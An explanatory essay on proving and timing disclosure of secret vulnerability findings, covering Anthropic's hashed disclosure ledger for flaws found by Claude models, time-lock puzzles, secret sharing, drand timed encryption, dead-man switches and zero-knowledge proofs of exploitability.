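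Many sponsors register trials but don't post the results. In *The Lancet* in 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 registered trials that had to post their results under American law. About 41 per cent had met the one-year deadline, and 64 per cent had posted results by the time of the study. The researchers could count the missing results because the trials were registered.

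### Fifteen hashes in April

The largest public test of these defences began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, but that more than 99 per cent of its findings had not yet been fixed, so they could not describe them. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

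To hold itself accountable, Anthropic published SHA-3 hashes of fifteen reports and attack programs, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. It promised to open every commitment within 135 days of telling the affected developers. In a footnote, it warned that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". It cited only the difficulty of inverting SHA-3, although binding depends on collision resistance.

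In July, Anthropic still had not replaced any of the fifteen hashes on the page with a document. This did not necessarily break the promise, since the deadline for a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August.

Fifteen hashes could not support a claim about thousands of flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the total relied on just 198 manual reviews. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if outside experts agreed with Claude's severity ratings for the remaining flaws as often as they had in those reviews, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The article accepted that Anthropic had some reason not to describe unpatched flaws, but pointed out that this kept outsiders from judging their importance.

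### How the ledger works

On 22 May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described it the next day in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). He counted up to 1,611 entries and noted that Anthropic was using "disclosed" to mean that it had told a program's maintainers, not the public.

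Each entry is a hash of a structured record about one flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the record includes an identifier, the affected project, the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm. The record also contains a SHA-256 hash of any program that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can open the report and keep the program sealed. Before hashing the record with SHA-3-512, Anthropic sorts the fields alphabetically and removes the spaces between them so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result.

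Anthropic reveals more about an entry in stages:

- Before it tells the maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a commitment date.
- Once it has sent the report, it adds the entry's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
- When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and normally publishes the full record.

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the list with a label. It might withdraw a finding because the finding was wrong, because somebody already knew about the flaw, or because an employee edited the record, which changed its hash. If Claude has found the same flaw twice, Anthropic marks one entry as a duplicate.

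These rules provide a public count and forbid deletion, but they don't ensure that Anthropic opens everything. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before the opening, the public only ever sees its hash and date. Outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't tell whether one corrected a typing error or retracted a false alarm.

The record has no field for a salt, but its contents would still be hard to guess. It usually contains several paragraphs of prose, a creation time to the nearest second and an eight-character identifier that stays secret until the opening. The identifier would be a weak salt by itself. Identifiers seem to use 32 different characters, so if Anthropic picks them at random, there are about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possibilities, which a computer could try in about thirty hours at ten million a second. Most of the protection comes from the prose.

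Anthropic doesn't mention a third-party timestamp for its ledger. It publishes a hash of the data behind each dated version, but only on its own website. Unlike a transparency log, the ledger has no short proof that a new version still contains everything in the old one. Someone who saved the full list in May could check this, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic's promise. A free OpenTimestamps stamp on each version would at least have proved that all the hashes in it existed by the day it was stamped.

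### A commitment dated before its own contents

Ghost, a program for publishing websites, had a flaw that let anyone on the internet read its database. Anthropic's public page for the flaw, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, contains the full record and a hash that begins 7531e6b7. To check that the record matches the hash, a reader downloads the record, applies SHA-3-512 and compares all 128 characters. Text copied from the web page won't match, because the displayed version has extra spaces and line breaks.

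A match would show that Anthropic hashed this record, but not when. The page gives the commitment date as 15 February 2026 at 00:31, the same minute as the discovery time in the record. But the record also gives its own creation date as 14 May, so the hash did not exist until May unless someone entered that date in February. By then, Ghost's developers had released a fix, and OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, had been online since 20 February.

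The hash is therefore no evidence that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the public did. The record itself contains better evidence, an email to Ghost's developers. According to the page, they acknowledged it on 15 February and released a fix the next day. The developers can confirm or deny this, much as Galileo's correspondents could say when his letters arrived.

Claude Mythos Preview later reported the same flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) has a commitment date of 8 May. Anthropic sent this second report to the maintainers the same day, almost three months after the fix. The page lists the finding as public from 20 May, two days before the ledger opened. Outsiders presumably first saw the hash and the record on the same day, so the commitment could not prove anything. When Anthropic merged this finding with the February one, it kept the hash and the record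 but removed the report and the timeline from the page.

Anthropic has become more careful about what it says the dates prove. In May, Anthropic (2026) presented the hashes as a way to prove a finding's existence and commitment date without revealing its content. In its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. By November, Anthropic (2026) was warning that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated a hash or first listed it. The warning is accurate, so an outsider should ignore the commitment date and ask when somebody else first saw the hash.

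### The count on 2 November

The ledger grew quickly over the summer and autumn. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models.

| | 22–23 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
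| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 7,349 |

Some of the 5,087 reports are not among the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, and it says these may include false alarms. It had also not yet reported many of the flaws the firms had confirmed.

The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 candidates have no entry. Many of them may be worthless. Anthropic publishes their total, but outsiders can't check it, and because these candidates have no hashes, Anthropic could quietly drop an embarrassing one.

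VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, found about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the November ledger. Together they make up 28 per cent of the ledger. VulnCheck put the duplicates at 4.4 per cent of all findings, but that total includes candidates that never had a ledger entry. In September, only two entries had been labelled duplicates. Anthropic explained that it had found that many of its reports described the same flaws, and it lowered three of its published totals as a result. Because deletion was banned, the surplus entries stayed visible after the correction.

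Garrity also found only 217 entries with the label "fixed", and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported this as the number of flaws that maintainers had fixed. Anthropic's count for the same date was 629. The counts probably differ because an entry keeps the label "disclosed" until its window closes, even if a patch is already out. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September and suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger carefully enough.

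### April's claims against the later figures

The small sample of 198 reviews was a good guide to how often the experts would agree with Claude. By November, Anthropic could compare severity ratings for 1,868 findings, and the outside firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly on 88 per cent of them.

The firms agreed with Claude's critical ratings, which had attracted the most attention, less often than this overall figure suggests. Claude had rated 302 of the 1,868 findings as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of those, or 56 per cent. They lowered most of the others to high. Altogether, the firms rated 189 findings as critical and 1,222 as high. That supports the claim that the model had found a great many serious flaws, but the further thousand critical ones that Carlini and colleagues projected had not appeared in these reviews. Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. Garrity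 (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had called 91.5 per cent of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

The later figures also partly supply the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie complained was missing. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic had asked them to review the most serious findings first, so the rate may be lower among the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed. The 94.2 per cent also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck. The maintainers had to check those reports themselves.

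The figures behind the confirmation rate also changed in a way that new reviews alone can't explain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives figures for 26 August of 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By 2 November, the reviewed total had risen by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts to "confirmed" or stopped counting some rejected findings. Either could be legitimate, but Anthropic mentions neither in its notes on changes between updates. The ledger's hashes can't show which happened, because they fix the details of individual flaws and not the verdicts behind the totals.

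### Late openings

The value of a rule that everything will be opened depends on its deadline. Anthropic's policy was to publish details after 90 days or once a patch was out, but it also said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch, and it allowed extensions. In June, Garrity (2026) found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten entries were still sealed after 90 days and that 168 more would reach 90 days within a month. Anthropic had added nothing since the launch, when it opened 27 findings.

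The next update came in late August. Some of its findings had earlier opening dates, including the Ghost flaw from February, which Anthropic lists as public from 3 June. But Garrity had seen no new findings in the ledger when he wrote on 9 June, so someone relying on the ledger's dates would conclude that Anthropic opened the Ghost finding earlier than it did.

In November, Anthropic shortened the disclosure window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI has made it more likely that others will find the same flaws. A shorter window also lets outsiders check the record behind each hash sooner. But Anthropic still holds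 the only copy of many of these records, so nobody else can open them if it misses a deadline.

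## Arranging for a secret to be disclosed later

With a hash commitment, Maria alone decides whether anyone else ever sees the document. To give up that choice, she has to put an encrypted copy where other people can get it, and arrange for the key to come out without her help. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | What opens the document | Who might read it early | What might keep it shut |
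|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | A long calculation that anyone can do | Someone with much faster hardware | Nobody bothers to do the calculation |
| Secret sharing | An agreed number of people combine their pieces of the key | The same number of people, if they collude or give in to threats | Too many of them lose their pieces or refuse |
| Threshold timed encryption | A network publishes the key at a set time | Enough colluding members of the network | The network closes before the date |
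| Dead-man switch | The author stops checking in | Anyone who holds the key or can set off the switch | The author's helpers do nothing |

### Time-lock puzzles

Encrypting a document with a key short enough to find by trying every possibility is not a reliable way to delay a reader, as *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) explains. If one computer would need about ten years to try every key, a thousand computers could divide the keys among themselves and finish in under four days. Even a single computer might happen to find the right key in the first week.

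In their own design, the solver must square a number over and over. Maria builds the puzzle like this:

1. She picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and calculates *n* = *pq* and φ(*n*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).
2. She estimates how many squarings the solver's computer can do in a second and multiplies this by the length of the delay in seconds, which gives *t*.
3. She encrypts the document with a random key *K* that is too long to guess.
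4. She picks a number *a* and calculates *b* = *a*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*, the remainder when *n* divides that enormous power.
5. She publishes *n*, *a*, *t*, the encrypted document and *K* + *b* mod *n*, then erases everything else.

The solver needs *b* to recover the key. The only practical way to compute it is to start with *a* and repeatedly square and take the remainder, *t* times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so two computers can't work on different squarings at the same time. Rivest and his co-authors compare this to pregnancy, since two women can't have a baby in four and a half months. They hadn't proved that the work must be sequential, but they knew of no way to split it up to any large degree.

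Maria has a shortcut because she knows φ(*n*). Powers of *a* repeat after φ(*n*) steps, so she can replace the huge exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder on division by φ(*n*). Take *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, with *a* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Maria knows that φ(77) = 6 × 10 = 60. Dividing 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so she gets the same answer by calculating 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. In an example this small, the solver would notice the numbers repeating, but with large random primes the cycle is far too long to help. For an *n* of 2,048 bits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if the solver needs trillions.

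Working out φ(*n*) from *n* is as hard as factoring *n*, so once Maria has erased the primes, she has no shortcut either. But anyone who can factor *n* can open the puzzle at once. This makes the puzzle a poor way to seal a secret factoring method, because someone else who finds one could use it to read hers.

### A 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule. Ron Rivest supplied a puzzle, LCS35, meant to keep it shut for another 35 years. He later explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he estimated the number of squarings the puzzle should require. A computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second in the programming language Java. He assumed that computers would get 22 per cent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 per cent faster each year after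 that, and calculated a total of about 80 trillion squarings.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the puzzle by accident in 2015. According to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, he ran the computation on one core of his home computer and told only close friends, in case somebody with a faster machine overtook him. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* identifies the processor as an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary consumer chip. He finished on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives the computing time as three years and three months. A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months, using a faster squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip its owner can configure for a single task.

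Neither found a way to skip any of the 80 trillion squarings, but Rivest had underestimated how fast computers would do them. Fabrot averaged roughly 750,000 a second, about 250 times the 1999 rate, whereas Rivest's assumptions implied a speed-up of only about twenty times by 2017. Some of the difference came from Fabrot replacing the Java program with a fast arithmetic library written in C.

Cryptophage's time is more worrying for anyone who wants to seal something dangerous. Rivest and colleagues had expected intelligence agencies to have computers only slightly faster than those sold to the public, but Cryptophage's chip was nearly twenty times as fast as Fabrot's desktop. If Maria's puzzle were meant to take the public five years, an attacker with a chip like that might read the document in three months.

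A puzzle can also remain unsolved for much longer than planned, since the delay begins only when somebody starts computing. By the time Fabrot sent in his answer, the laboratory had merged into a larger one, whose director had never heard of the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues thought the method was best suited to delays of less than a month.

Rivest has since issued a replacement puzzle. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that the new puzzle requires 2<sup>56</sup> squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, with a larger *n*. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected time of at least 15 years, while Rivest said in his talk that he had aimed for 50 years. The puzzle would take 150 years at Cryptophage's 2019 speed.

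### Splitting a key among several people

Rivest and colleagues recommended trusted agents when the exact date matters. In the simplest arrangement, called key escrow, Maria publishes the encrypted document and gives the key to a custodian, who promises to release it on a certain day. *Delay and Escrow in the blockchain* (2023) lists what an untrustworthy agent could do: fail to deliver the key on time, release it early, or quietly tell friends. Maria could give copies of the key to several custodians in case one loses it, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

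Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a way to protect a key against both loss and leaks. The key's owner splits it into *n* pieces, one per person, so that any *k* pieces recover the key and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Suppose that her key is the number 42 and she wants any two of three friends to be able to recover it. She picks a random slope, say 30, and calculates points on the line 42 + 30*x*, keeping only remainders on division by the prime 97:

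- Ben gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 72.
- Chloe gets the point at *x* = 2, which is 102 − 97 = 5.
- David gets the point at *x* = 3, which is 132 − 97 = 35.

Chloe and David see that the line rises by 30 from her point to his. They subtract two steps of 30 from Chloe's 5, which gives 5 − 60 = −55, and add 97 to get the key, 42. Ben alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one slope would have given him 72, so all 97 keys remain equally likely. A real key is a much larger number and needs a larger prime. To require *k* people instead of two, Maria replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which *k* points determine.

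With eleven holders and a threshold of six, the secret can still be recovered if five holders lose their pieces, and it stays hidden if five leak theirs. Shamir notes that a filing cabinet with the same rule would need 462 padlocks, and each person would need 252 keys.

A threshold that is too strict can make the secret unrecoverable. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its election because one of three trustees had lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to see individual votes or decide the outcome. It decided to rerun the election with a threshold of two, accepting the risk that two trustees might collude.

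A low threshold also makes coercion easier, since a criminal or a government has to pressure fewer people. If Maria names the holders, outsiders can judge whether they are independent of her, but an attacker then knows whom to threaten. She can choose holders in different countries, so that no single court can order enough of them to hand over their pieces. She can also replace the pieces every year by drawing a new line through the same key. If the holders destroy their old pieces, a thief can't recover the key by combining pieces stolen in different years.

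Even honest holders can't vouch for the document. They can check that their pieces belong to one key, but, as Rivest and colleagues pointed out, the message encrypted with that key could still be junk.

### A network that publishes keys on schedule

The 1996 paper also proposed agents who would each publish a list of public keys for future dates and release each matching private key on its date. Anyone could use the public keys to encrypt a document, and the agents would not store anything for users. A list with one key for every day of the next fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes.

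Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, replaced the list with a single public key and a clock. They used the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that runs software called drand to produce public random numbers. The members hold pieces of a secret number *s*, which they generated together so that no machine ever held all of it. At regular intervals (every three seconds on one of its networks), they jointly sign the number of the current round. Maria can work out which round will fall at noon on 1 March 2030 and encrypt her document so that the signature on that round will decrypt it.

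The calculation uses points on elliptic curves. Multiplying a point *G* by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the number from the result. The network's public key is *P* = *sG*, and a public function *H* turns a round number *ρ* into a point. When the round arrives, the members publish the signature *sH*(*ρ*). The scheme also needs a function *e*, called a pairing, for which *e*(*xA*, *yB*) = *e*(*A*, *B*)<sup>*xy*</sup>. Maria picks a secret number *r*, publishes *rG*, and derives her encryption key from

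*e*(*P*, *H*(*ρ*))<sup>*r*</sup> = *e*(*G*, *H*(*ρ*))<sup>*rs*</sup>.

Once the signature is out, anyone can calculate

*e*(*rG*, *sH*(*ρ*)) = *e*(*G*, *H*(*ρ*))<sup>*rs*</sup>,

which is the same number. The members never see Maria's document or know that it exists, and they do the same work for a million waiting documents as for none.

In 2023, the network had 23 nodes, and any 13 could produce a signature. Thirteen dishonest nodes could therefore sign every future round in advance and read everything people had sealed, without outsiders being able to tell. If eleven stopped working, the remaining twelve could not sign. The League spreads its nodes over several continents and cloud providers to make both failures less likely.

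Shared software can undermine this protection. McClurg's *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (2025) describes a flaw present from June 2024 to February 2025. One rogue operator could have sent commands on behalf of the other nodes, removed them one by one, lowered the threshold and recovered the whole secret. The developers had paid for an audit of the cryptography, but the mistake was in how the nodes exchanged messages. The developers are confident that nobody exploited the flaw, because the removals would have been obvious to other members.

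A more ordinary risk is that the network closes before a document's opening date. In 2023, the developers found that a new network called fastnet did not quite follow a technical standard. This didn't make it insecure, but the League voted to close it and have the members delete their pieces of the key. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, warned that nobody would be able to decrypt documents due to open after the closure. The League didn't know who the affected people were, so it couldn't contact them. Authors could encrypt their documents again for the new network only if they were still alive, heard the news and still had the documents.

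The planned closing date was December 2023, but drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. Even if the network survives, a large quantum computer could break its cryptography. drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023) suggested relying on the scheme for at least five years.

### Dead-man switches

A dead-man switch releases a secret when its owner stops checking in. Maria might send a signed message every week to a program that publishes the key if she misses two. Unlike a fixed release date, this lets her postpone the release for as long as she is alive and free, and it gives an enemy who wants the secret kept a reason not to harm her.

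In the best-known case, disclosure depended on people rather than a program, as far as outsiders can tell. In summer 2010, WikiLeaks posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file" a few days after it published tens of thousands of classified documents about the war in Afghanistan. *Mysterious 'insurance file' posted on WikiLeaks* (2010) reports the common interpretation that volunteers would send out the passphrase if the US authorities shut down the site or something happened to its founder, Julian Assange. Anyone who had downloaded the file could then read it. One theory was that it held 15,000 Afghan documents that WikiLeaks had held back to reduce harm.

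On 16 October 2016, WikiLeaks posted three 64-character strings on Twitter, labelled "John Kerry", "Ecuador" and "UK FCO". Many readers decided that Assange was dead and that these were the keys. Gizmodo (2016) pointed out that WikiLeaks had called each one a "pre-commitment". They were hashes of material it had not yet released. A volunteer soon confirmed that Assange was well, but he had lost his internet connection. WikiLeaks first blamed an unnamed state and then, according to Snopes' *WikiLeaks' Julian Assange Isn't Dead, Just Offline* (2016), Ecuador, whose London embassy was sheltering him. A program set to release files if he stopped logging in might have released everything because of the outage.

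The opposite failure is that the secret is never disclosed. When British police arrested Assange in April 2019, it was unclear whether the arrest was meant to trigger a release, and The Week's *After Julian Assange’s arrest, fate of 88GB ‘insurance’ files uncertain* (2019) could not say what would happen to a larger file from 2016. As *Time-lock encryption* observes, it is hard to imagine how mathematics could detect an assassination, so someone has to notice the event and decide whether it calls for disclosure. Outsiders can't check that such a person exists. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, he was said to have arranged for others to get the full archive if anything happened to him. StealthMonger's *dead man switch* (2013), a post to a cryptography mailing list, noted that an opponent can inspect an open-source program but not instructions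 to a lawyer.

Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013) quotes Bruce Schneier, who had a different objection to Snowden's plan. In Snowden's place, he would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than about being killed to keep them secret. A researcher who arranges for a working attack to be published when she dies faces the same danger, because anyone who wants to use it has a reason to kill her.

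WikiLeaks also discovered how hard it is to control an encrypted file once copies are circulating. In 2011, two *Guardian* journalists printed a password in a book, believing it had expired. It opened a file of US diplomatic cables that was by then available online. Associated Press' *WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that WikiLeaks had been removing sensitive passages and complained that the disclosure had jeopardised this work. WikiLeaks then published all 251,000 cables itself. *WikiLeaks publishes all 251,000 US embassy cables* reports that Reporters Without Borders suspended its copy of the site because readers might be able to identify informants. The insurance file was separate and, according to WikiLeaks, had a different key, but anyone who downloaded it could also read it if its password leaked.

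### Automatic or discretionary release

If a sealed packet about silkworms opens a year too early, its author may lose some credit, but if a method for breaking a widely used cipher is released too early, other people may lose money or private records. Suppose Maria encrypts such a method in 2026 for release in 2030, when engineers expect to have replaced the cipher. In 2029, many hospitals still depend on it. The network will publish the key on schedule anyway because it has no information about hospitals, and Maria can't recall the file because thousands of people have copied it.

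She could avoid this by keeping the right to postpone, but then she could announce every year that the world isn't ready. Tom couldn't tell a responsible delay from an empty file, so he would be no better off than with a bare hash.

A middle option is a release date that a panel can postpone. Maria could publish the encrypted document and split the key among seven people, with a threshold of four. They would release the document in 2030 unless they agreed to wait another six months, and they would publish their reasons for each extension. A majority would decide, since any four could open the document or keep it closed by refusing. The panel would need to include people who wanted the document open, because if Maria filled it with friends, she would in effect regain her veto. To limit the extensions, she could also encrypt the key to a network round in 2040. The document could then be opened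 that year even if the panel had good reasons to wait, provided the network and its cryptography lasted that long.

Gailly and colleagues suggest that, instead of a round number, the network could sign a statement that some condition holds. Maria's condition might be that hospitals have stopped using the cipher. Such a condition is much harder to automate than a date. Somebody has to decide what counts as a hospital and collect the figures, and whoever reports them to the network controls the release.

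She could also limit who can read the document when it opens. If she encrypts it with the public key of a body that maintains security standards, then seals the ciphertext until 2030, only that body can read it when the seal opens. The seal still opens automatically, but people who understand the danger decide whether to tell everyone else. They could learn about the attack years before the public and start repairs, but the public would have to rely on their account of it.

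The last compromise is to separate the claim from the method. Maria writes one page with the cipher's name, a rough estimate of the computing the attack needs and a recommended replacement, and she seals it for automatic release. The full method stays with the panel. The page could still help an attacker by revealing which cipher was worth studying, so she would have to choose the release date carefully. After its release, Tom would know exactly what she had claimed in 2026 and could hold her to it, but he would still have no evidence that the attack worked.

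## Zero-knowledge proofs of holding a working attack

Maria can show that a secret method works by using it to solve a problem Tom chooses, as long as he can check the answer without knowing how she found it. Mathematicians settled claims this way before astronomers used anagrams.

### The contest of 1535

In the early sixteenth century, Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, learned to solve equations of the form *x*³ + *px* = *q* but did not publish his method. His pupil Antonio Maria Fior knew it, boasted about it, and in 1535 challenged the arithmetic teacher Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other and left them, sealed, with a notary.

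All of Fior's problems were of dal Ferro's type (Katscher 2011, *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*). One was to find a number that makes five when added to its own cube. Tartaglia found a general rule on 12 February, eight days before the deadline, and solved all thirty problems within two hours. Fior could not solve the problems Tartaglia set him. Much of this story comes from Tartaglia's own account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*.

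Tartaglia's thirty correct answers were strong evidence that he had a rule by the deadline, but no evidence that he had it when the contest began, and he did not. Failing a challenge is evidence against a claim only if the challenge tests what the person claimed. Fior lost even though he had a real secret. According to MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia*, dal Ferro had shown Fior how to solve only one type of cubic, and Tartaglia's problems were of many kinds.

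In 1539, the Milanese physician Girolamo Cardano asked for the rule and, failing that, for the solved problems. Tartaglia refused, because he thought a single solution would give the rule away. In modern notation, the exact answer to *x*³ + *x* = 5 is

∛(√(25/4 + 1/27) + 5/2) − ∛(√(25/4 + 1/27) − 5/2).

A good mathematician would notice that 5/2 is half of five and that 25/4 is the square of 5/2, and could soon work out the rest. The rounded answer, 1.516, reveals far less about the rule, but it is weaker evidence of knowing it because anyone can find the number by trial and error. Tartaglia eventually gave Cardano the rule in a poem, after Cardano swore never to publish it. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cardano published it in 1545 anyway.

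### When the answer is the secret

Challenges work well for some modern claims. If Maria says she can factor enormous numbers, Tom can multiply two large random primes and send her the product. When she returns the primes, he knows she can do it but not how. Other people still have to trust that Tom didn't give her the primes.

It is harder to prove that you know a software flaw without revealing it, because the demonstration is usually the attack itself. If Tom asks Maria to make his server do something it should never do, he can record whatever she sends. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws therefore often accept a video of the attack. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, object that a researcher can easily doctor a video, and that a video can't prove which software was running.

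A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dilemma. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The secret information that makes the statement true, here Maria's attack, is called the witness. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives the three properties that such a proof must have:

- Completeness: the verifier accepts a true statement from an honest prover.
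- Soundness: the verifier rejects a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the witness.

Almost every large program has a flaw somewhere, so Tom would learn very little from a proof that one exists. Maria needs a proof of knowledge, which shows that she has the witness.

### A proof with small numbers

The German mathematician Claus Schnorr devised a simple proof of knowledge in the 1980s. A small example of it uses remainders on division by 23. The powers of 4 then repeat after eleven steps, so exponents can be replaced by their remainders on division by 11. Maria's secret is 3, and her public value is 18, the remainder of 4³ = 64. She wants to prove that she knows which power of 4 gives 18.

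1. Maria picks a random number, 5, called a nonce. She sends Tom 4⁵, which leaves 12.
2. Tom sends back a random challenge, 4.
3. Maria multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds the nonce. This gives 4 × 3 + 5 = 17, which leaves 6 on division by 11, and she sends the 6.
4. Tom checks that 4⁶ equals 12 × 18⁴. Both sides leave 2, so he accepts.

The two sides match because each is 4 raised to the power "nonce plus challenge times secret". Tom could find a secret this small by trying all eleven possibilities. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find the secret on an ordinary computer.

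Without the secret, Maria could prepare for only one challenge. If she expected a 4, she could choose the response 6 first and work backwards to find that she should open with 12. But if Tom then sent a 5, she would not know the right response. She would guess the challenge correctly one time in eleven, and real systems have so many possible challenges that her chance would be negligible.

Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same opening number knows the secret or can easily calculate it. If Tom had sent 5 instead of 4, the correct response would have been 9 instead of 6, and the difference, 3, is the secret. This is why the exchange proves that Maria knows the secret, and why she must never use the same nonce twice.

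Tom can work backwards too. He could pick the challenge 4 and the response 6 himself, calculate the 12, and write down a perfect record of a conversation with Maria that never happened. Because he could make such a record alone, he learns nothing about her secret from a real one and can't use it to convince anyone else, provided he picks his challenges at random.

### Removing the live questioner

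Maria may want to convince thousands of people, and she can't answer a challenge from each of them. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to have a hash function choose the challenge instead of the verifier. Maria calculates her opening number, 12, then hashes it together with the statement she is proving and uses the result as the challenge. She publishes 12 and her response. Anyone can recalculate the hash and do Tom's check, even years later.

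She can't choose the opening number to suit the challenge, because changing it changes the hash unpredictably, but she can keep trying different numbers. With only eleven possible challenges, she would need about eleven attempts to get one she had prepared for, so a real system needs an astronomically large number of possible challenges. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, describe non-interactive proofs of this kind as essential for blockchains, whose computers can't each exchange messages with the prover.

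As with a hash commitment, Maria should include her name in what she hashes and get a timestamp for the result.

### Turning a software flaw into a statement

Schnorr's proof handles one equation. To prove something about software, Maria must express the program's behaviour as a very large set of equations or logical operations, called a circuit. Josh Baron, who managed research on this at DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave SC Media the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if its input is a useful exploit and 0 otherwise. The prover shows that she knows an input that makes the circuit output 1.

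Take a program that reserves space for a ten-letter name but copies in whatever the user types. Maria turns its flaw into a statement in four stages:

1. She fixes the program by publishing the exact version that the proof is about.
2. She models its execution as a list of states, one for each step, showing the instruction and the contents of the processor's registers. The circuit checks that each state follows from the one before.
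3. She defines a forbidden state. Here it is any state in which the program writes outside the ten reserved spaces.
4. She keeps her input, an eleven-letter name, as the witness.

The public statement is then "I know an input that makes this program write outside its reserved space within 50 steps."

Memory makes the second stage computationally demanding, because a program can read a value it stored a million steps earlier. Checking the whole memory at every step would take too long, so Green and colleagues make a second list of every read and write, sorted by memory address. The circuit checks that both lists contain the same operations and that each read returns the value most recently written to that address.

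Green and colleagues suggest more serious forbidden states than a misplaced letter, such as a program turning on a device's microphone when that should be impossible, or giving an ordinary user an administrator's powers.

### Cheesecloth and the DARPA programme

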